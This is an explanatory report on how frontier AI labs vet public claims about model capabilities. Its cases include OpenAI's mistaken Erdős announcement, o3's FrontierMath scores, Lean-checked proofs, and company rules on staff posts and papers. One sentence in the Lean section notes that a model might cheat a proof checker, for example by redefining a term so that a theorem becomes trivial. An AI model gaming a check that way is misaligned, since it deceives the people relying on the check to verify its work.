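# Internal Review of Public Capability Claims at Frontier AI Labs

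## What a capability claim is and who makes it

A *capability claim* is a public statement about what an AI model can do, cannot do, has done or will soon do. Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models, and their employees often make such claims. For example, an employee might announce that a model has solved an old problem in mathematics, or say that it cannot yet help an amateur make a weapon. Investors, legislators, safety researchers and customers act on these claims, often with little other information.

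Suppose a lab employee is about to post that a model did something remarkable. Any check of the post by someone else before release counts as *vetting*. People tend to confuse two kinds of vetting, but a post can easily pass one and fail the other. In a secrecy review, the checker looks for anything that should stay private. In an accuracy review, the checker asks whether the statement is true and whether the evidence supports it.

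An *overclaim* is a capability claim that is stronger than the speaker's evidence supports, and an *underclaim* is one that is weaker. Silence counts as an underclaim when readers had reason to expect a report. Overclaims get more attention, but a lab that keeps quiet about a dangerous new ability also leaves the public with a mistaken view of what AI can do.

### The parts of a claim

A checker needs to know what a claim should contain. Six parts matter: the model, the elicitation, the task, the measure, the comparison and the evidence. *Elicitation* means the prompts, tools, computing effort and number of attempts that testers use to draw a capability out of a model. The task is often a *benchmark*, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, so that people can compare models on the same footing. Here is an invented claim with all six parts in it (tokens are the fragments of text that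 a model reads and writes, and testers use them to count computing effort):

> Heron 3, the version now on sale, solved 35 of 50 unpublished graduate-level mathematics problems at least once in ten attempts. It had a code tool and could use up to ten million tokens per attempt. Eight doctoral students with four hours per problem solved an average of 20. Two outside mathematicians graded every answer, and the transcripts are public.

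Almost nobody would post that. A more likely post is "Heron now beats the experts at maths", and each detail it omits could mislead readers in a different way.

| What the post leaves out | What a reader may then believe |
|---|---|
| Model: Heron 3, the version on sale | Every Heron product can do this, or "AI" in general can |
| Elicitation: ten attempts, a code tool, ten million tokens | An ordinary user will get the same answers from one quick question |
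| Task: 50 unpublished graduate-level problems | The model can do mathematical research |
| Measure: solved at least once | The model is right 70% of the time, when its rate on a single attempt might be 30% |
| Comparison: eight doctoral students, four hours per problem | The model outdoes professors working at their own pace |
| Evidence: outside graders, public transcripts | Nothing definite, since a graded result and an employee's impression now look alike |

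Leaving out the elicitation setup probably does the most harm, because the setup's effect on a score is large and hard to guess from outside. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models much higher token limits than testers usually allow. Raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, though that figure rests on only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge across many fields, raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to five million added an average of 11.9 points. Results varied widely around both averages. Higher limits added only about 0.3 points on a software benchmark and about as little on a medical one, so a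 reader can't apply a standard correction to a score reported without its setup.

The choice of measure also matters. In those experiments a model could submit answers repeatedly, and most of the benchmarks counted a task as solved if any submission was right. When the team scored only the first or last answer from models that had received no feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points when the software marked each answer right or wrong, and 9.3 points when it did not. A lab could honestly report either figure, but the lower one is closer to what a customer would see, because a user who doesn't already know the answer cannot supply that feedback.

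Omissions like these are routine even when authors have thousands of words to work with. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 academic papers that test language models. It estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. Among full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off, only 21.2% disclose the setting used. The median paper tested models well behind the best available at the time, so omitting the model's name tends to produce underclaims in this literature. A paper can report that "AI fails" at a task when the model that failed was a cheap, older one. Lab staff mostly talk about their newest model, so they presumably overclaim more often, though the audit does not cover them.

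The labs' own documents have some of the same gaps. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its items largely overlap with the six parts above, including the exact model version, the elicitation, the scoring method and the human baseline. A follow-up, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared three labs' reports from spring 2025 with the checklist. The labs reported many details inconsistently, and the weaker areas included example test items and, again, elicitation conditions.

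### Four types of claim

A complete claim can still be false, and how to find out depends on what type of claim it is.

The easiest type of capability claim to check is a measured result, such as "Heron 3 solved 35 of 50". Someone with access to the test logs can count the successes, rerun a few problems and see whether the wording matches the setup. A colleague of the author can do this, and for a short post it might take an afternoon.

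Logs are much less useful for checking a claim of novelty or credit, such as "first to solve", because they show what the model produced but not whether someone else had already produced it. The checker has to search the literature and ask specialists, most of whom work outside the lab. The checker also has to establish how much of the work the humans did. OpenAI staff made a mistaken claim of this type in October 2025, when they announced that their model had found solutions to open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found those solutions in existing papers.

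Claims of absence ("the model cannot yet do this") are the hardest to support, because a failed test can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not draw it out. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models reach higher scores when testers allow large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate each generation by more than the last. In October 2024, Anthropic conceded on its page of safety policy updates that some of its tests for dangerous capabilities had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. In February 2026, it reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

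In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Saying that a capability cannot be ruled out is a weaker and more careful claim than saying that a model has it or lacks it, and is often all that the evidence supports. When a lab flatly claims that a model cannot do something, a checker should ask how hard the testers tried and what result would have changed their minds. McCaslin and colleagues want labs to publish the answer to the second question.

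A checker can make sure that readers will recognise a forecast as a forecast and that it is definite enough to turn out wrong, though nobody can check whether it is right on the day it appears. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, includes items on a forecast's assumptions, its uncertainty bounds and the conditions that would falsify it. "Models will soon do real mathematics" has none of these, while "Heron 4 will solve 45 of the same 50 problems by July" at least has a condition that would falsify it.

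Real statements mix these types. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress that automation could plausibly explain. An announcement that the company had crossed this threshold could be a measurement or a prediction, so readers would need to know which.

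### Where the claims appear

The table lists the main channels from the least formal to the most.

| Channel | Who usually writes or speaks | Who mainly reads or listens |
|---|---|---|
| Personal posts on social media | One researcher or executive | Followers, journalists, staff at rival labs |
| Interviews and podcasts | Executives and well-known researchers, often unscripted | The general public, journalists |
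| Company blog posts | Research and communications staff | Customers, software developers, the press |
| Research papers | Research teams | Other researchers |
| System cards | Safety and testing teams | Safety researchers, journalists, regulators |
| Risk reports | In-house risk specialists, with executives' approval | Safety researchers, policymakers, outside evaluators |
| Investor filings | Executives, finance staff and lawyers | Investors, securities regulators |

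System cards and risk reports carry most of the detailed evidence. A *system card* is the document that a lab publishes with a model, reporting its tests, risks and safeguards. A *risk report* covers the lab's models together and sets out the lab's argument for how large their catastrophic risks are. Labs publish risk reports periodically rather than with each release, and Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months. Its specialists draft the report, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it. The public version may leave out trade secrets or information that could help someone do harm, but Anthropic commits to disclosing that each such redaction exists. Between these documents, the company also publishes separate reports on model behaviour, such as *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

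A claim's formality has little to do with how many people it reaches. A personal post can spread worldwide in an hour, while few people will ever finish a 186-page risk report like the one Anthropic published in August 2026. Most of the audience learns about formal documents second-hand, from accounts that omit parts of the claim. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) opens by stating, without qualification, that Anthropic has a model more capable than its flagship, Claude Mythos 5. The article explains further down that the improvement concerns tasks "relevant to internal use", and it leaves out the scores. An employee who condenses a system card into a post makes similar omissions.

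### Why outsiders depend on the labs

Outsiders can do some checking of a released model by buying access and running their own tests, as McFadyen and colleagues did. But labs also have models that outsiders cannot buy access to, and some of these are stronger than anything on sale.

The "Model 2" just mentioned is the clearest example. Anthropic disclosed it in its *Risk Report* (2026) of August 14. Axios reported that staff used it heavily for coding, autonomous work and generating data, that they found it noticeably better for many internal tasks, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release. Its policy requires a risk report to cover an internal model only if the company determines that the model could pose certain risks well beyond those of models already covered.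 The public therefore learns of such a model when the company decides that it meets this condition or discloses it voluntarily.

Anthropic gave two measures of how much better Model 2 was, with rather different results. The Chinese business journalist Lü Qian (吕倩, 2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, describes the first, CoBench, as a set of 449 real research problems from inside Anthropic. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, while Anthropic would expect 85% or more from a system able to replace its technical staff. The second measure is a general index that combines many benchmarks, on which Model 2 led by about 1.5 points, with a wide margin of error. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), estimates that this lead equals about one month of ordinary progress. The older models also rank differently on the two measures, with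 Mythos Preview ahead of its successor Mythos 5 on CoBench but behind it on the index. An Anthropic employee posting in August could have cited a real number to support either "a big jump" or "a month's progress".

Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic built it for internal work and did not give it a full range of general skills. That may well be right, but outsiders can only guess, since both figures come from Anthropic's own tests on a model that only Anthropic can run. Outside evaluators, the independent organisations that test models or review labs' claims, have more access, but the lab sets the terms. For its review of one section of the August report, the evaluator METR worked solely from Anthropic's internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it redacted nothing, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review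 of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

Commentators differ on why Anthropic disclosed Model 2. Lü points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and reads the report partly as a signal to investors that the company still held the lead. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with revealing alarming things that it had no duty to reveal. These readings are compatible, and neither affects whether the figures are right. Overall, AI developers are disclosing less. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a fall from 58 to 40 in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers make public.

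The labs' advantage also has limits. In the same August report, Anthropic said it was less confident than before in its assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research, because its most concrete task-based tests could no longer measure improvements in its models. An employee with full access to Model 2 would have known far more about it than any outsider but might still have struggled to say how capable it was.

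## How false capability claims get published

OpenAI's mistaken Erdős announcement of October 2025 developed over three posts by three employees. The claim was true in the first post but false by the last, which makes the episode a rare example of how a lab full of experts can publish an overclaim.

### The Erdős posts

Paul Erdős posed many problems, which are scattered across the literature along with their solutions. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects more than a thousand of these problems and marks each, roughly speaking, as "open" or "solved".

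On 12 October, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck posted that the company's GPT-5 model was "superhuman at literature search". His example was problem 339, as eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) recounts. Bubeck wrote that the model had "solved" it (the quotation marks are his) by realising that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. His description was accurate and hard to mistake for a claim of new mathematics.

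Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then reported that, in a wider search, GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. This was accurate too, but to understand it, readers now had to know what being listed as open on Bloom's site meant.

Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote, "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He added that all had been open for decades.

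The word "unsolved" made the claim false, because all ten problems had already been solved. "Found solutions" is ambiguous, since a person can find a solution in a library, and "listed as open" refers only to a problem's status on a website.

A second reader could have caught the error without doing any mathematics, either by asking to see one of the solutions or by asking Sellke, a colleague, for the solvers' names. Each solution was a paper by someone else, such as the 1961 article that settles problem 1043.

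Bloom publicly corrected the claim, calling the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site only means he personally doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wrote "this is embarrassing". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote "Hoisted by their own GPTards". Weil deleted his post and said he had misunderstood Sellke's, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down*. Other OpenAI staff who had amplified the claim apologised.

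People sometimes publish misleading claims about results they understand. The Decoder pointed out that Bubeck knew what the model had contributed and still used the phrase "found solutions". A reviewer who checked only for literal truth would have passed that phrase. A better test is what an ordinary reader will believe after reading the claim.

What GPT-5 actually did was worth reporting. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester et al., 2025) later described the search accurately. The solution to problem 1043 was in a brief side comment between two theorems, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier German paper, which GPT-5 translated and explained. The solution to problem 515 followed from a 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor his question. An ordinary web search would probably have missed both. Bloom called the model's search ability useful and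 impressive, and saw no need to describe it as something else.

### How a true statement turns false

Weil's post dropped Sellke's qualifier "listed as open". The claim was accurate only with those words, but they looked safe to cut. Critics' words also change when they are repeated. The Decoder quoted Bloom as complaining of a "misinterpretation", a milder charge than the "misrepresentation" that the other outlets printed. Someone vetting a post should therefore compare it with the original result, because the most recent summary may already be wrong.

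The word "open" made the mistake easier. Bubeck and colleagues explain that in practice it meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one, but most people take it to mean that nobody has solved the problem. Counts that rely on the label are ambiguous for the same reason. In a later project, an AI system and human experts screened 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open, and reported 13 successes. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions that the system found in the literature, and because nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were unsolved. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a carefully curated collection of open research problems, had to remove one on re-review because its answer had already been published.

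Rivalry leaves less time for such questions. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Weil was racing anyone, but a year later the labs plainly were. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, as Aaronson reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Academics feel the same pressure. In October, three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result because they had heard rumours of an AI proof in their field, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). If a lab can lose the credit for a famous theorem by waiting a day, it will soon drop a review that takes a week. Rivals also catch each other's mistakes, as Hassabis's reaction showed, but only after the public has read them.

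Sometimes the speaker is simply wrong, even though nobody dropped a qualifier or hurried. Experts who can judge a proof, for example, may not know whether it is new. Bubeck and colleagues include a cautionary example from Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who had wondered for years about a question in coding theory. GPT-5 gave them a proof of one half of the answer, and they worked out the other half. They were delighted until they learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the whole result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's argument was exactly the same as his. When they later asked GPT-5 Pro about the question, it named Alon's paper.

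People also misjudge how much AI helps them, even in work they do every day. In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

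In February 2026, METR published early results with newer tools that no longer showed that slow-down. Developers who returned from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though the margin of error for each figure included no effect. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers had stopped submitting tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The gap between belief and measurement still matters for vetting. Lab employees often say in interviews that a new model has doubled their output, and they may be right, but a reviewer should ask whether anyone measured the change.

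### Claims that are true and still mislead

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, on which no earlier model had passed 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the benchmark, tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%.

Neither OpenAI's 25% score nor the lower score that Epoch later measured was false. OpenAI had tested a pre-release model with a lot of computing power, while the o3 it eventually sold was a different version, tuned for speed and everyday use. Epoch added that OpenAI might have used better tools around the model, and that the two tests covered different sets of problems. OpenAI's presenter had mentioned an "aggressive" computing setting, and the company's chart also showed a lower score close to Epoch's, but most people remembered the 25%.

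The popular version of the claim left out two of the six parts on the list, the model and the elicitation. But an accuracy review in December 2024 might well have passed the announcement itself, since it was true of the model OpenAI had then. It became misleading four months later, when OpenAI began selling a weaker model under the same name. To catch that, someone has to recheck old claims on release day and publish the new number beside the old one.

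A lab can also mislead with a perfectly accurate ranking (picking the best of many privately tested variants is another way to do it). "State of the art" usually means that a model has the highest average score on some benchmark, while readers take it to mean that the model is better in general. Oh (2026), in *Position*, measured the distance between these two meanings on ten public leaderboards, which cover language, images, speech, video, tables of data and time series. For each pair of top models, Oh checked whether the one with the better average also had three properties that readers tend to assume:

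- Its lead is large enough to matter. Oh divides the average lead by the standard deviation of the lead across tasks, and the result must exceed 0.2, the conventional threshold for a small effect.
- It wins consistently, on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Its lead is stable, meaning that one would have to remove more than 20% of the tasks to reverse the ranking.

An invented example shows how a model can come first and still fail.

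| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 75.0 |
| Model B | 60 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 69.6 |

Model A leads by 5.4 points on average and passes the test of size, at about 0.33. But it scores lower than Model B on four out of five tasks, and Model B leads on average if Task 1 is removed. A lab could truthfully call Model A state of the art even though most customers would be slightly better off with Model B.

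On average across the ten leaderboards, about 54% of the comparisons failed at least one test. The rate ranged from 39% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge for language models, to 75% on a time-series benchmark. It was 44% on LiveBench, the other general language-model benchmark in the set. The failure rate for the kind of model that frontier labs sell is therefore somewhat lower than Oh's headline figure of "more than half". But failures on MMLU were most common among the top ten models, the ones companies boast about, and the best model there led the runner-up by just 0.08%.

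A ranking can fail a test and still be correct. Oh argues that the wording should match the evidence, and that "ranks first on this benchmark" would often be more accurate than "state of the art". The lab already has the score for every task, so a reviewer can count the wins in a few minutes and ask for the more modest phrase if there are too few.

### What a proof checker settles

A year after the Erdős posts, the labs announced far more than Weil had, and this time the new mathematics was real. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, by Aaronson's count in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Later that month, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems.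 Both results came with proofs in Lean.

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. An author writes the definitions, the theorem statement and every step of the proof as code, and a core program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The check works the same way no matter who wrote the proof or whether any human can follow it. This was a great help in October, when people struggled to follow the proofs. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that apparently no human had yet understood almost any of them. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had long worked on proving the Unique Games Conjecture, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

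Lean can check in hours whether a proof is correct, which might take human referees months. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, counts 722 papers in OpenAI's release, around 45% of them with some Lean code. Researchers have since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow had not verified the proof but already considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. Benchmark scores don't give outsiders that kind of assurance.

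Lean's kernel checks the formal statement, which may differ from the one in the press release. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Nobody could prove that version, so someone would soon notice the error. An error is more dangerous when it leaves the statement true but weaker or easier than the famous one.

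Lean code often proves a weaker statement than the paper it accompanies. Xena estimates that, of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI posted code alongside each paper and never claimed that the code proved the main theorem, but a reader who sees "with Lean proof" will assume that it does. The difference is sometimes harmless. Fortnow notes that the Lean proof about the exponential-time hypothesis gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper but still refutes the hypothesis.

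The best protection is to settle the formal statement of a problem before anyone attempts a proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) does this for a benchmark of 68 open problems. Most of the formal statements come from a public library, and Bloom reviewed the ones the team generated. A program called Comparator then accepts a proof only if its statement is identical to the trusted copy, the proof uses no extra axioms, and the Lean kernel rechecks it from scratch and accepts it. This blocks several ways for a model to cheat, such as redefining a term so that the theorem becomes trivial.

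Somebody still has to read the trusted copy, which can be a large job. Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, and its statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the relevant ones. Running the checker can also be hard for an outsider. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and the Xena blogger did not have enough memory to compile it until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. The Lean code for the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is even longer, at 17.4 million lines, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026).

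Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. If OpenAI had attached a flawless Lean proof to each of the ten Erdős solutions, Weil's post would have been just as false, because the mathematics was already right and the error was in calling the problems "unsolved". *From Solvers to Research* counts 57 entries in a community register of AI work on the Erdős problems in which AI worked without significant human help and no comparable literature is known, and another 24 in which somebody found comparable literature afterwards. So in roughly three out of ten of these cases, work that looked original at first had some precedent. This figure is only a rough guide, because "comparable" is a loose word and the entries vary a lot, but it is high enough that a lab should search the literature before it says "first". Since the Erdős episode, Bloom and other mathematicians have posted AI literature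 searches that found no solution on the problem site, as easily obtained but inconclusive evidence that a problem is open.

Deciding whom to credit takes more judgement than deciding whether a result is new, because a new proof can still rely heavily on other people's ideas. Moshkovitz found the citations in the Unique Games paper "often irrelevant and confusing". AGMAI is an independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consults. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that labs search the literature for related ideas and cite whoever had them first, even if the model rediscovered them independently.

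A finished proof doesn't show how much human help went into it. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most of its October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Outsiders would need the prompts and logs to confirm that. AGMAI asks labs to publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for every result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company published ten such summaries, estimates of computing effort and statistics on how many problems it had attempted. Ten summaries for 372 results are a start toward meeting AGMAI's request. Anthropic took a simpler approach with its own refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The paper's repository page carries the labels "Primarily AI-generated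 text" and "Human understanding: some parts".

Statistics on attempts matter because a proof doesn't show how often the model fails. Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Their benchmark counts failures as well as successes. They gave five AI systems $300 per problem and no human guidance. The best, GPT-6 Astra, solved 3% of the problems, and the others solved none. The test probably understates what the models can do, because Bloom deliberately picked the hardest and most interesting open problems, and a model could lose a point by failing to turn a good argument into Lean code. Still, a reader who had seen only the year's announcements would have guessed a much higher success rate.

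Human referees can judge most of what Lean doesn't check, but the work takes many people. In the second round of First Proof, another test of AI on research mathematics, thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions for correctness, novelty, exposition and accurate citation, with two or three referees on each. At that ratio, reviewing OpenAI's 722 papers would take more than 500 referees.

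## How labs review staff statements and research papers today

Google and Meta each publish a code of conduct that covers what staff may say publicly, and the relevant rules mostly concern secrecy or reputation. In a *reputation review*, the checker asks whether a statement will embarrass the company or help its business. At either company, the main things to check about Kevin Weil's Erdős post would have been whether it revealed trade secrets and whether he was entitled to speak for his employer. The post revealed no trade secrets, and as a vice president he was presumably entitled to speak for OpenAI.

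### Posts, interviews and talks

Google's code of conduct, last updated in January 2024, covers outside communications in a chapter called "Preserve Confidentiality". Employees, including those at Google DeepMind, must not disclose confidential information in social media posts or to the press. They also must not seem to speak for Google without authorisation. Anyone who wants to give a public talk on the company's behalf checks first with a manager and the communications department.

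Google also says staff should generally consult two more detailed policies before any external communication. Unless those policies add a review step, only the author checks a personal post. A Google DeepMind engineer could write "our public model can now do research mathematics" without breaking any of the rules above, even if the claim were false.

Google has at least warned its staff about accuracy in workplace conversations, which nobody reviews in advance. In 2019, HR Dive reported, it issued guidelines for discussions among colleagues in which it warned against "false or misleading statements about Google's products or business".

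Meta (2026) asks staff to get permission more often. Its code of conduct gives an example in which a technology blogger invites an employee who is well known in online forums for AI expertise to do an interview. The employee should read Meta's External Engagements Policy and submit a request if the policy calls for one. The company then judges whether the interview meets its requirements and "has business value to Meta". An employee who wants to start a blog or a YouTube channel about working in tech applies through the conflict-of-interest process instead. A manager reviews the request, sometimes with a specialist team, and the employee has to wait for the answer.

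Neither example involves fact-checking. Meta approves the interview beforehand, so an exaggeration the employee makes during it goes out unchecked. Meta also tells employees to ask themselves, before they send a message or speak, "How would I feel if this became public?" That question helps employees catch indiscretions, but it would not have stopped Weil if, as seems likely, he was happy for his claim to be public.

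Another clause in Meta's code comes closer to vetting claims. Staff must complete a "Risk Review" before making "external representations about our privacy and data security practices". The clause doesn't cover claims about what models can do, but it means that a large AI developer already requires review based on a statement's subject, regardless of the channel.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a social media policy for its staff, and a web search found none. In a notice about its policy on raising concerns, however, OpenAI (2026) says that confidentiality agreements bar current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, though they keep the right to report problems to government agencies. It cites the technology's implications for national security.

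A lab can be strictly secretive and still post a lot on social media. Thubron reports in *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession* that Calvin French-Owen, who worked at OpenAI until June 2025, described the company as secretive but obsessed with X, and said it "runs on twitter vibes". This is one former employee's impression, though the Erdős episode fits it well.

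The best evidence of how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reviews staff statements is a case in which it objected after an employee had posted. In February 2025, Benjamin De Kraker published a personal ranking of AI models for writing code, placing Grok 3, which xAI had not yet released, below OpenAI's offering. By his account, xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, because even writing "Grok 3 – TBD" revealed confidential information. Musk had announced the model on the same platform more than a month earlier, as Futurism noted in *Poster's Paradise*. De Kraker kept the post up and resigned. Musk called it "weird" that an engineer had to leave over this, according to Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird" that an xAI engineer was forced*.

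De Kraker's post was a capability claim that was unflattering to his employer, xAI. An accuracy reviewer would have asked what tests supported the ranking. By his account, xAI said it objected to his mentioning the model. The ranking may also have annoyed someone, but outsiders cannot tell. Either way, a colleague who watched this happen would have learned to keep quiet about unreleased models, but not how to make accurate claims.

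The evidence on Anthropic is indirect and does not show whether the company has rules on staff posts or papers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate large parts of white-collar work, as eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) notes. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded with an accusation of "fear-mongering". Amodei is evidently willing to speak out despite some political backlash, but this is poor evidence that the company's engineers are equally free to do so. Anthropic's staff may also have had less freedom than usual to speak publicly in 2026, because US law limits what a company can say before it sells shares to the public.

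### Research papers

A paper can hurt a lab more than a post can, because rivals may learn a method from it. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI later built ChatGPT on it.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, citing seven current and former scientists at the lab who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to an excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers related to generative AI wait six months before release, and researchers often have to convince several staff members that a paper deserves publication. One current researcher could not imagine the company releasing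 the transformer papers today.

A six-month embargo is a secrecy review with a commercial purpose. It delays news of what a lab can do, so it tends to produce underclaims. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* recounts that some of the scientists told the newspaper DeepMind had also held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Neither sort of paper necessarily gives a rival a method to copy, so in these cases the reviewers seem to have been protecting Google's reputation, and perhaps its relations with a competitor.

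These accounts come from unnamed people, some of whom had left DeepMind. Without a count of the papers DeepMind held back, outsiders cannot tell whether it did this routinely or in only a few cases. The report of an embargo is more specific, and it is easier to believe because a lab that makes its money from AI products has an obvious reason to want one.

Meta made a similar change later in 2025. Its Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) had been unusually free to publish. Two people told The Information that FAIR's research would now have to go through an additional review before publication (*A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group*). Meta wanted the lab to contribute more to its products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. The change bothered Yann LeCun, a co-founder of FAIR and its chief scientist, so much that he mused to colleagues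 about quitting the role. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* links his thoughts of leaving partly to Meta's choice of someone else as chief scientist of its new superintelligence labs.

Meta's code of conduct directs staff to an internal "Publication Review Wiki", so the company has some written procedure. The press accounts do not describe what FAIR's new reviewers look for. Given Meta's reported motive, they probably look for information that competitors could use.

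### Two departures from OpenAI

The most detailed first-hand account of publication review at a frontier lab comes from Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. His teams had led work on the company's first several system cards, and he had helped write several versions of its publication policies. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that OpenAI had become so high-profile, and its outputs were reviewed "from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about, though he did not list the angles. He had not always agreed with OpenAI's stance on publication review. He thought it reasonable for companies to have some constraints, but said that OpenAI's had "become too much" for him.

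He had other reasons too. He lacked time for the research he wanted to do, thought he had done much of what he came for, and wanted to be and appear less biased. He argued that policymakers needed to hear that AI was improving very quickly, but that people often dismissed such statements as hype when they came from the industry. If he is right, a lab's overclaims also make its accurate warnings harder to believe.

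In a press report the next day, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Meyer (2024) put Brundage's complaint more strongly than he had, writing that OpenAI had placed "increasingly restrictive limits" on what he could say in published research. Brundage had blamed the company's prominence and the number of reviewers, and had not said that anyone tightened the rules. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that independent work would let him have a wider impact, and the company offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. He had not decided whether to accept, since doing so might compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

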